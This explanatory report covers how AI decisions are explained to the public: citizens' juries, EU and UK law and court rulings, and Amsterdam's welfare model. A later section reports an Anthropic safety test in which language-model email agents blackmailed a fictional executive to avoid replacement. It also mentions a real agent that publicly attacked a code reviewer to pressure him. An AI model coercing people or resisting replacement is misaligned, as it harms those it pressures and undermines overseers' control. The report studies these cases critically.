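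### Two citizens' juries

Surveys usually reach people before they have thought much about a subject. A citizens' jury gives a small cross-section of the public several days to hear from experts, question them and discuss a policy problem. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019 to consider whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the decisions less accurate.

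Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. The organisers chose the 36 jurors from 451 applicants, aiming to match the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match the public's attitude to AI. Before the juries began, 64% of jurors were uncomfortable with leaving more decisions entirely to automated systems, the same share as in a national survey.

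The Jefferson Center, an American organisation that developed the method in the 1970s and helped run these juries, describes the programme. For two days, the jurors learned about AI and the law and heard opposing arguments about accuracy and explanation. They then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding whether someone accused of a minor offence should be charged or offered rehabilitation. For each use, they voted for one of three systems:

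- **System A** was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its reasoning in full.
- **System B** was as accurate as an expert and could say which factors mattered, but not how.
- **System C** was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation.

| Decision | System A | System B | System C | Jurors who thought an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
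| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Job shortlisting | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Minor offences | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

On the medical decisions, the jurors largely agreed that accuracy can be enough without an explanation. They thought a more accurate system would save lives and waste fewer kidneys, and that stroke patients rarely ask how a doctor reached the diagnosis. One juror compared being matched with a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won".

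Accuracy mattered less to jurors in recruitment, because they doubted that there was one best person for a job. An explanation could also help rejected applicants do better next time. In the criminal case, they wanted the accused person to be able to discuss the decision, and many doubted that AI could handle something so complicated without human involvement. Jurors worried about biased data in both cases, although some thought AI might correct the biases of human decision-makers.

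The juries did not consider loans. A refused loan is probably most like a rejected job application, since the applicant wants to know what to change and may suspect bias. But the recruitment vote was the least consistent of the four, and a third jury might have voted differently again. Manchester's jurors split equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B after hearing the same evidence.

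The choice of witnesses may also have affected the votes. For the medical decisions, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the other two, the witnesses were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results harder to compare. Testimony from a rejected job applicant might have further strengthened the case for explanations.

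The organisers set the accuracy of the three systems to give jurors a clear choice, not to match real products. As van der Veer and colleagues point out, a simple model is sometimes about as accurate as a complicated one, and in those cases the jurors' votes do not justify choosing the opaque system.

### From the juries to official guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, helped pay for the juries because it was writing guidance with the Alan Turing Institute on how to explain AI decisions. Its interim report followed in June 2019. Hubbard (2019) introduced the report in an article for the ICO, *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*, by asking whether people should get the same information about a criminal justice decision as about a medical one.

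The jurors' influence is easiest to see in the ICO's draft guidance. According to HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, most jurors thought that organisations generally need not explain an automated decision if they would not usually explain the same decision made by a human. SCL's *Explaining AI decision making* reports that, under the draft, organisations should consider the context, and people who would expect an explanation from a human should expect one from whoever is accountable for the AI system. The draft therefore used the jurors' comparison with human decisions to establish when people should get an explanation, rather than when one is unnecessary. The ICO had also consulted industry, so the jurors may not have been the only source of the idea.

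The guidance distinguishes explanations of how an organisation designed and runs a system from explanations of a particular decision. It also sets out six types of explanation, which the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* and the Alan Turing Institute describe. The last column shows what each might mean in the loan case:

| Type | What it covers | What the bank could tell the applicant |
|---|---|---|
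| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in non-technical language | Which missed payments counted against her |
| Responsibility | Who develops and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review | The lending manager's name and number |
| Data | What data went into the decision, and how | Which credit records the bank used |
| Fairness | What the organisation does to prevent unfair treatment | How often the system wrongly refuses people in different groups |
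| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable and secure the system is | How often it is wrong, and who checks |
| Impact | How the system may affect individuals and society | What the bank has done to find out whether it shuts some neighbourhoods out of credit |

Of the six types of explanation, opacity most directly obstructs the rationale. The jurors' choice was mainly about the rationale, so voting for system C did not mean rejecting the other five. A hospital could use system C and still tell patients who is responsible for it, what data it uses and how often it makes mistakes. Jurors in Coventry asked who would be responsible if system C made a fatal mistake, which suggests they would have wanted at least some of this information.

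The final guidance came out in May 2020. As SCL's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) points out, it is practical advice to organisations, not a statutory code. The ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI* now carries a notice that the guidance is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025.

### Survey answers and jury verdicts

In the 2024 national survey, only 8% of people put accuracy ahead of explanation, but 86% of the jurors chose the unexplained system for strokes and 92% chose it for kidneys. It would be easy to conclude that people stop wanting explanations once they know more about AI. The jurors had started out as uncomfortable with automation as the public, which gives this some support. But the survey and the juries differed in several other ways:

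| | 2024 survey | 2019 juries |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | AI decisions in general | Four particular decisions |
| Options | Included leaving decisions to humans | Three automated systems |
| Cost in accuracy | Unstated | Stated for each system |
| Preparation | A short introduction | Several days of evidence and discussion |
| Participants | 3,513 people from a random panel | 36 paid volunteers |

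Any of these differences could have affected the results. Someone who wanted humans to decide could say so in the survey, but could not vote for it in the jury. Explanations also look more attractive when a question doesn't mention the loss of accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but nobody had asked them whether they would accept less accuracy in return.

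Changing the decision people have in mind is enough to change their answers considerably. The same jurors, with the same general preparation, gave system C 33 votes for decisions about kidneys and eight for decisions about minor offences. In the national survey, the difference was smaller but in the same direction, with more people worried about transparency in loan decisions than in cancer scans. A survey respondent thinking about courts and a juror thinking about strokes might therefore give different answers without disagreeing.

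An earlier project by the RSA, a British charity, also combined a survey with a jury. The RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* reports that in April 2018, 60% of 2,074 UK adults opposed automated decision systems in recruitment and criminal justice. The jury, which had 25 to 29 members and met for four days, was more willing to accept such systems under certain conditions. Its members would consider an automated system deciding pay rises and promotions if employers were open about using it and about its criteria. They supported AI in the National Health Service, which they trusted, but were much more worried about facial recognition by the police, whom some of them did not trust.

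The RSA had the impression that the discussions had calmed some of the more alarmist fears, but it did not base this on a comparison of votes before and after. The AI company DeepMind funded the jury, although an advisory board helped to keep it independent. Still, the result suggests that "oppose" in a survey can mean "oppose unless certain conditions are met", and a short questionnaire may not let people say so.

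The juries are more useful than the survey's general question to a regulator writing rules, because they show that the same people want different things from different systems, but the survey is much better evidence of how many people hold a view. Researchers could separate the effect of information from the effect of the question by asking a large random sample about the juries' four decisions and three systems, and by having jurors vote on them on the first morning as well as after the evidence. If most people already chose system C for strokes before hearing any evidence, the jurors' days of learning would explain little of the difference between the jury and survey results.

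## Laws and court rulings on explaining automated decisions

Legislatures and courts can make a bank disclose what jurors and survey respondents can only say they want to know. A judge may also have to decide whether the explanation a real person received was good enough, which few researchers have done. The most detailed ruling of this kind concerns an Austrian woman who wanted a mobile phone contract.

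### A phone contract for €10 a month

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see the data organisations hold about them. If an organisation makes an important decision about someone by purely automated means, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this was a right to an explanation. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts, sceptics pointed out that the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. Selbst and Powles replied in 2017 that the binding rights, taken together, required an explanation in practice.

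The dispute ended in February 2025 with the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated check by the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had found her a poor risk.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the check. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told CK enough. It had given her a score and said certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this information did not allow CK to understand how the company had arrived at her score. Dun & Bradstreet told her nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the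 company had complied. CK then went to court to have the ruling enforced.

The second court noticed a more serious problem. The information CK had received showed very good credit standing, yet the phone company had refused her a contract on the grounds that she could not afford €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet had apparently not described the assessment that led to the refusal.

The court asked an expert what CK needed to know. According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Richard de la Tour's (2024) opinion as the Court of Justice's adviser on the case, the expert said CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, and an explanation of how the company turned each fact about her into a number for the formula. To let her check this, the company would also have to give her the details of at least 25 comparable people, without hiding their identities.

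### What the Court accepted as an explanation

The Court of Justice held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation, but it did not adopt the expert's idea of one. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, briefly and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company also can't excuse itself by saying its calculations are too complicated.

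The Court based these requirements on CK's rights under the GDPR to state her view and contest the decision, which she couldn't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It left the court in Vienna to decide whether that would be enough.

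The ruling fits the experimental evidence fairly well. Many lay people could not use even a four-box table of a model's errors, so a scoring formula would probably have been useless to CK without help. But the expert was trying to solve a real problem, because CK had already received a simple account that seemed wrong, and another could be wrong too. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to check whether the explanation was accurate. The Court of Justice required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached the actual result and why this differed from the one it had disclosed, but did not give her the means to check the answer herself.

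The right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German company SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so a bank can't avoid the duty by having an officer click to confirm. If the bank instead had an officer decide without ever seeing the score, like the insurer in Buijsman's example, the applicant would probably have no claim under Article 15(1)(h) and would have to ask the officer for reasons.

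The right is also of limited use to one person because it takes so long to enforce. The judgment came more than five years after the first Austrian ruling in CK's favour, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Within two weeks of the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) had written about it to the trade body that represents credit-scoring firms. If those firms change their standard letters, their customers will benefit without having to sue.

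### Who gets to see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion, because the data protection authority or a court must weigh the interests in each case. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the expert's 25 comparison cases.

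This is close to Danaher's suggestion that auditors inspect secret systems on the public's behalf, and it partly solves CK's problem with checking. A judge with expert help can compare the company's plain account with its calculations, but only after a dispute has begun and only if the authority or court has the necessary skills. The Vienna court also worried that CK would still be unable to check anything herself. She would have to trust the judge, though that is more reasonable than trusting Dun & Bradstreet.

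### When nobody has a faithful explanation

The expert in CK's case could name a formula and the values that went into it. The Court therefore did not have to consider a model like many current systems, whose decisions even their own developers can't faithfully explain.

The words "actually applied" in the 2025 judgment seem to require explanations to be faithful to the model. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) cites a 2017 argument by Edwards and Veale that legal rights to explanation provide weak guarantees because they don't require this faithfulness. It adds that someone who challenges a SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. The judgment addresses part of this criticism but does not specify how to establish that an explanation is faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that researchers have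 many ways to measure faithfulness, and that anyone who uses explanations in practice must choose among them. A bank could therefore choose the measure on which its explanations score best.

The Court's suggestion about varying the data is the most promising solution, because the bank can follow it by rerunning the model, without understanding how the model works. Unlike Shapley values, it can also distinguish model A, which refuses people who have both a low income and a flagged postcode, from model B, which refuses people who have either. A higher income alone would have got the applicant the loan under model A but not under model B. If the bank tells her whether a higher income would have been enough, she learns something true and important about the model.

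The bank could also tell her that she would have got the loan with a higher income and a different postcode. This is true of both models, so it conceals the difference between them. The Court did not say which variations a company must report, and 20 facts about each applicant allow a great many. Requiring the company to report the effect of changing each fact on its own would prevent this evasion, but it would miss other combinations of changes.

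*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses the example of credit scoring to argue that customers need a justification more than a technical explanation. The lender should set out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and show how these lead to the decision. A supervisor could review this argument, and a customer could dispute it, without seeing the model's inner workings. This would be much better than a list of percentages. But if a bank refuses someone because of a score and then constructs a respectable argument for the refusal, it has not told her the actual reason. The approach works much better if an officer has to make the argument for refusal before the bank decides, and approves the loan if that argument fails.

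The judgment also leaves open what happens if a bank cannot explain its model. Since complexity is no excuse, the natural conclusion is that the bank must use a model it can explain or have a person make the decision, but the Court did not say so.

### Two earlier rulings on secret models

Courts in the Netherlands and Wisconsin had already reached opposite results in cases about secret models. The Dutch case, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), concerned a system that combined data from public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, partly because it feared people would adapt their behaviour. It also had no duty to tell people that the system had processed their data.

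The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim. But the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life only as far as necessary, and the government had to show that the legislation went no further. Because the model was secret, the court could not check what the system did or whether it was biased against poorer people and immigrants. It found the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and ruled that it violated the right to private life. Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case, notes that the government did not appeal.

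A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report that included his scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Its developer treated the formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how it had weighed the facts about him. He argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the answers and criminal records that went into the scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence.

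The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required every report that includes the scores to warn the judge in writing that, among other things, the formula is secret, the scores describe groups instead of individuals, and some studies have raised questions about whether the tool wrongly rates minority offenders as high risk more often than others.

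The warnings are accurate, but a judge can do little with them because they are the same in every case and don't show whether a particular defendant's score is too high, or by how much. By contrast, the note in the apartment-price experiment helped people because it identified the unusual apartments. Wisconsin justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the justices' lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem, since neither side's lawyers could answer many of the court's questions.

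Differences between the cases partly explain the results. The Hague court was reviewing a whole law, while the Wisconsin court was reviewing only Loomis's sentence, which it thought other evidence supported. Loomis also knew that he had a score, while many people in the Dutch system did not know about theirs. Neither court could see how the model worked, but the government bore the consequences in The Hague and the defendant bore them in Wisconsin. The Dutch approach seems better, because only the party keeping a model secret can end the uncertainty. The procedure in CK's case would have avoided much of the difficulty, because the developer would have had to show the formula to the court.

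### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply even when a decision is not fully automated. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates of these duties by postponing most of the rules on "high-risk" systems, which include those used for credit scoring. Under the Act, a provider is an organisation that develops a system or has it developed, and a deployer is one that uses it, such as a bank.

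| Article | Who informs whom | What they must provide | What the recipient can do with it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider informs the deployer | Instructions for using a high-risk system | Interpret its output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 50 | Providers and deployers inform people who meet AI or its output | Notice that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | Decide how far to rely on it | 2 August 2026, with a delay until 2 December 2026 for marking the output of older systems |
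| 86 | The deployer informs an affected person who asks | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Decide whether to contest it | 2 August 2026, but it relies on a classification that applies from 2 December 2027 |

Article 86 entitles the loan applicant to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the bank if the bank based its decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision significantly affected her, and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. This would help an applicant whose loan officer considered the score along with other factors, because the GDPR right might not cover her.

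It is unclear whether she can use Article 86 yet. The 2026 regulation did not change the article, which formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system until then. Even after that date, the Act will cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. Under this wording, a bank that keeps its current model could avoid Article 86 for years.

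Lawyers and campaigners also disagree about how much Article 86 adds. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that its practical effect may be limited because the GDPR right overshadows it. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would bring Article 86 close to the standard in CK's case. If courts read it more narrowly, a bank might satisfy it by saying that the score was one of three things the officer considered.

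Article 13 is meant to inform deployers, such as the bank. The European Commission's *Article 13* page explains that deployers must be able to understand a high-risk system's output and use it appropriately, and that the system must come with clear instructions. These should help the bank's staff notice when a score is unreliable. The applicant has no right to see the instructions under this article, but she depends on them because the bank can't explain a model to her if it bought the model without understanding it.

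Article 50 requires much less information but reaches far more people. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, providers must ensure that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or another AI system, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. These duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a note from the law firm Goodwin. Telling people that they are talking to a machine doesn't explain why it gives a particular answer, and it doesn't help the applicant, who never talks to the scoring model.

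For now, her strongest right in the EU is the one the court established in CK, and that could change too. In July 2026, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process.

### Duties to publish

Some laws and official policies require public disclosure even if nobody requests it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of the most powerful AI models to publish a safety framework on their websites, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. The law addresses catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it doesn't help someone who suspects a bank of treating them unfairly.

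In practice the frameworks are for regulators, researchers and journalists, who can compare what a company promised with what it did and publicise any difference. Only California's attorney general can sue for the law's penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Companies may remove trade secrets from the published version if they describe what kind of information they left out and why. The company therefore makes the first decision about secrecy, unlike in the procedure in CK's case.

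SB 53 also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This addresses the practice, documented by Zhu, of changing commitments without telling readers. It may not end the practice, because the law does not require a list of changes, and a company could justify a revision in general terms while leaving readers to find the weakened promises. Little official evidence on compliance exists so far. The state's first annual summary of serious safety incidents is not due until 2027, and it will not cover whether frameworks are accurate or readable.

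The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is aimed more directly at the public. It covers government tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact directly with people. Each record begins with a short plain-language description and a contact address, followed by technical details for specialists. Someone refused a benefit could use a record to find out that a tool exists, what it is for and whom to ask about it. The record would not include the reason for the refusal, and the standard does not apply to private banks.

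In 2024 the government made the standard compulsory for central departments through policy rather than law, so departments that ignore it face no legal penalty. In March 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records had appeared by that January. The total has grown since, but it is hard to judge without knowing how many tools the government uses. A citizen who finds no record can't tell whether the department has no such tool or has failed to report one.

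## Four cases of explaining AI to the public

Laws that require institutions to explain their systems assume that people can use the explanation. In four recent cases, developers tried to explain a real system, an experiment or an accident to outsiders, and enough people responded in public to show some of what they understood. The first case is about a simple model that a city government built. The other three are about language models, and the public learned of them mostly through the press.

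All four cases are prominent and went at least partly wrong, so they cannot show how often explanations fail. They also cannot show that different wording would have worked better, because nobody tried two versions on similar audiences. Nobody tested what the outsiders understood, so the only evidence is what they said and wrote. But one case is enough to disprove a general rule, such as the assumption that people who understand a system will accept it.

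### A welfare model in Amsterdam

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project together, and the fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed less to catch fraudsters than to stop people from running up debts by receiving money they would have to repay.

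The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up the contribution of each fact about an applicant, so that staff can see how each one moves the score. Smart Check used 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out nationality and gender.

The developers also knew a good deal about the model's faults. In May 2022 they tested it on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants, and found that it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. They also checked the caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others.

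Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of this first model on four measures. They show why "is it fair?" was so hard to answer:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
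| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of needless investigations. An imperfect model can't be equal on every measure if one group's applications need investigating more often. When the city retrained the model, giving some past cases more weight than others, the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities nearly vanished on the chosen measure. But the gap on the last measure grew, and full-time parents were at a greater disadvantage than before.

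The city was unusually open about all this. It described the model in a public register of algorithms and gave journalists its code and documents when they asked. According to the city's research site openresearch.amsterdam, the team had also given a detailed presentation in late 2021 to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups, including welfare recipients, the people the model would score. The team explained the model's purpose, its data, the factors it considered and the checks for bias, and answered questions.

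In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. It objected that the model used year of birth as a sign of risk, that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that the city was using algorithms on residents without democratic control. The team removed age and some other factors and carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to agree. That seems unfair to its members, since the city dropped age after they had objected to it.

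Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, knew the model far better than most outsiders and wanted it stopped. He pointed out that evening out the errors between two large groups could leave the model unfair to smaller ones, such as migrant women, and that this would be hard to notice. Elected city councillors had much less chance to form a view because they heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

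In 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly any better at finding the applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than other applicants. In November the official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a biased algorithm to the city council. The project had cost roughly €500,000.

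Residents will find conflicting accounts of how the pilot went. The city's research site reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer people wrongly flagged, and that the check for bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account is more convincing because Lighthouse Reports published the underlying figures, which city staff had calculated for it, though the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. The public Algorithm Register is worse, because its *Researchworthiness* entry marks the model as out of use but still lists its advantages, including more equal treatment of different groups and better accuracy than staff. Someone edited the page in September 2025, nearly two years after the city gave up on the model, and left those claims in place.

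The council's members understood the model well enough to improve it, but they still opposed it. They disagreed with the city about whether a machine should rank people who need welfare by how suspicious they look, and no description of the model could settle that. The presentation failed to win the council's consent, but it worked well if the purpose of explaining a system is to let people object for good reasons. The city would have saved money by listening to the council's objections.

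The case also shows a limit of interpretable models. Anyone could see how each fact changed an applicant's score, but nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports could explain why the model flagged too many people. More than half of the past cases used to train it had warranted investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants, so the model's threshold for flagging people was probably too low. The reversal depended on who applied that summer as well as on the formula, so the formula alone cannot explain it.

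Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. The city therefore gave applicants a more thorough explanation of a model it never adopted than of the process it now uses to decide whether to investigate them.

### An experiment about blackmail

In May 2025, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model had tried to blackmail a fictional manager during a safety test to avoid being replaced. Anthropic published the details the following month, along with results for other companies' models.

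The researchers had each model act as an email agent at an invented company. An agent is an AI system that uses software to carry out tasks as well as answering questions. The model could learn from the company's emails that an executive planned to replace it that day with a system that had different goals, and that the same executive was having an affair. The researchers wrote the emails so that honest alternatives, such as appealing to the board, seemed bound to fail. They ran the main version 100 times with each of 16 models and counted how often the model used the affair as a threat.

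The blackmail rates, now outdated, ranged from 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to about zero for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 blackmailed 80% of the time and its GPT-4o 15%. No model misbehaved when the emails contained neither a threat to the model nor a conflict with its goals.

Anthropic worded its post carefully. It called the scenarios artificial, admitted that it had deliberately closed off the ethical options, and reported that it knew of no such case in real use. Its charts were less careful, because the one near the top showed only five popular models, all at 79% or above. The full chart, in which four of the 16 models were at 15% or below, appeared much further down.

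News organisations kept different parts of this. Semafor's headline, *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025), kept the most important condition, that the blackmail happened in simulations. The BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, left this out, and someone who read only the headline could easily have thought that the product behaved this way. Fortune (2025) quoted Anthropic's warning about forced choices but gave 79% as the lowest rate, which is true only of the five models in the first chart. The Jerusalem Post wrote of misconduct in up to 96% of "tested scenarios", which sounds like 96 out of 100 different situations, but it was one situation repeated 100 times. On the technology site Slashdot, readers joked about Skynet and *2001*. The jokes show which ideas the story brought to mind, but not what those readers believed.

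The strongest criticism came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that an AI's makers do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers loved their animals and collected striking anecdotes, such as one about a chimpanzee who saw a swan and signed "water bird". The field collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee signed and found that its trainers had been prompting it without realising.

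Summerfield and colleagues make several objections to the blackmail study and others like it:

- The scenario pushed the model towards blackmail, so the result reveals little about how often a model would do this in ordinary work.
- Much of the alarm comes from the story. A model that wavered between two conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might be doing the same thing, but nobody would call it a threat to humanity.
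- The researchers describe models as "willing to intentionally" cause harm, as if a model had one settled character. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly has not revealed any desire to break kneecaps.

They also complain that many studies of scheming rely on anecdotes and lack control conditions. That criticism is less fair to the blackmail study, which reported how often the behaviour occurred and included a condition in which it disappeared. Their objection to the contrived scenario is harder to answer, and Anthropic had already conceded much of it.

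Someone on Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the researchers built the scenario that way to have something to describe to policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). On that view, the experiment was partly public communication from the start.

This approach has a reasonable defence. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes such case studies as concrete anchor points for otherwise abstract dangers. Once researchers can point to a particular failure, developers can measure it and try to prevent it. The paper also cites a real incident in which a volunteer on a software project rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Although this was not blackmail, it was close enough that the 2025 scenario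 no longer looks absurd.

Developers then worked on the problem. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has got a perfect score on the test, never resorting to blackmail. Haiku 4.5's score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because that model had trained on similar scenarios, and the paper warns that such training can hide a problem without fixing it. Sonnet 4.5, which had the same kind of training, rarely blackmailed but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Those later models learned from broader material, including examples of good advice on ethical dilemmas and stories about AIs that behave well. Lynch and colleagues report that models from several companies still fail in other simulations.

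Kutasov and colleagues also think the older models did this because their safety training had covered conversations but hardly any work as an agent. On their account, the models treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story might. Claude behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which gives some support to the comparison with an actor. The comparison is not very reassuring, though, because an agent with access to real email could do real damage while acting out a story.

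This more complicated explanation has also been misreported. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* said that the problem was "now considered solved", although Anthropic had written that fully aligning highly intelligent models remains unsolved and that its checks cannot rule out catastrophic behaviour.

The blackmail story succeeded in reaching many people who had never thought about the subject. They learned that such a thing could happen, but were much less likely to learn how probable it was. An official deciding what to do about AI agents needs to know both. Anthropic could have made it harder for journalists to omit the condition or the number by putting both in the same sentence: "In an invented office where we had blocked the honest options, this model chose blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, and we have never seen it happen in real use."

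### A comparison with the conscious mind

In July 2026, Anthropic's interpretability researchers published a book-length paper on what they call the J-space. They had found a way to see some of the concepts a language model uses but doesn't include in its output. Natural language autoencoders have the same purpose.

The method, called the J-lens, starts from the long list of numbers that each layer of the model produces. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculate how much a small change in those numbers would raise or lower the chance of the model using that word later, on average over many texts. The "J" stands for Jacobian, the mathematical name for a grid of such effects. The researchers can then take the numbers from partway through the model's processing and list the words the model is closest to using. For example, while a model answers a question about the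 capital of the state containing Dallas, the list might include "Texas".

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that these patterns are a small part of what happens inside the model but have a special role. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) quotes the company's examples, including Claude silently noticing bugs in code and activating concepts unrelated to what it is writing. The researchers thought this resembled the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience. In that theory, separate systems in the brain do most of their work unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared space that makes it available to the rest of the brain for speech, planning and reasoning.

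Anthropic built its public explanation around a comparison with the human brain. Its post begins with the reader's brain, which controls breathing and posture without the reader noticing but also produces thoughts that are "consciously accessible". *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, an article for IBM (Bergmann, 2026), quotes the company's disclaimer that none of this shows whether Claude is conscious in the way people are, or feels anything at all. But Axios counted more than 200 uses of the word "conscious" in the paper.

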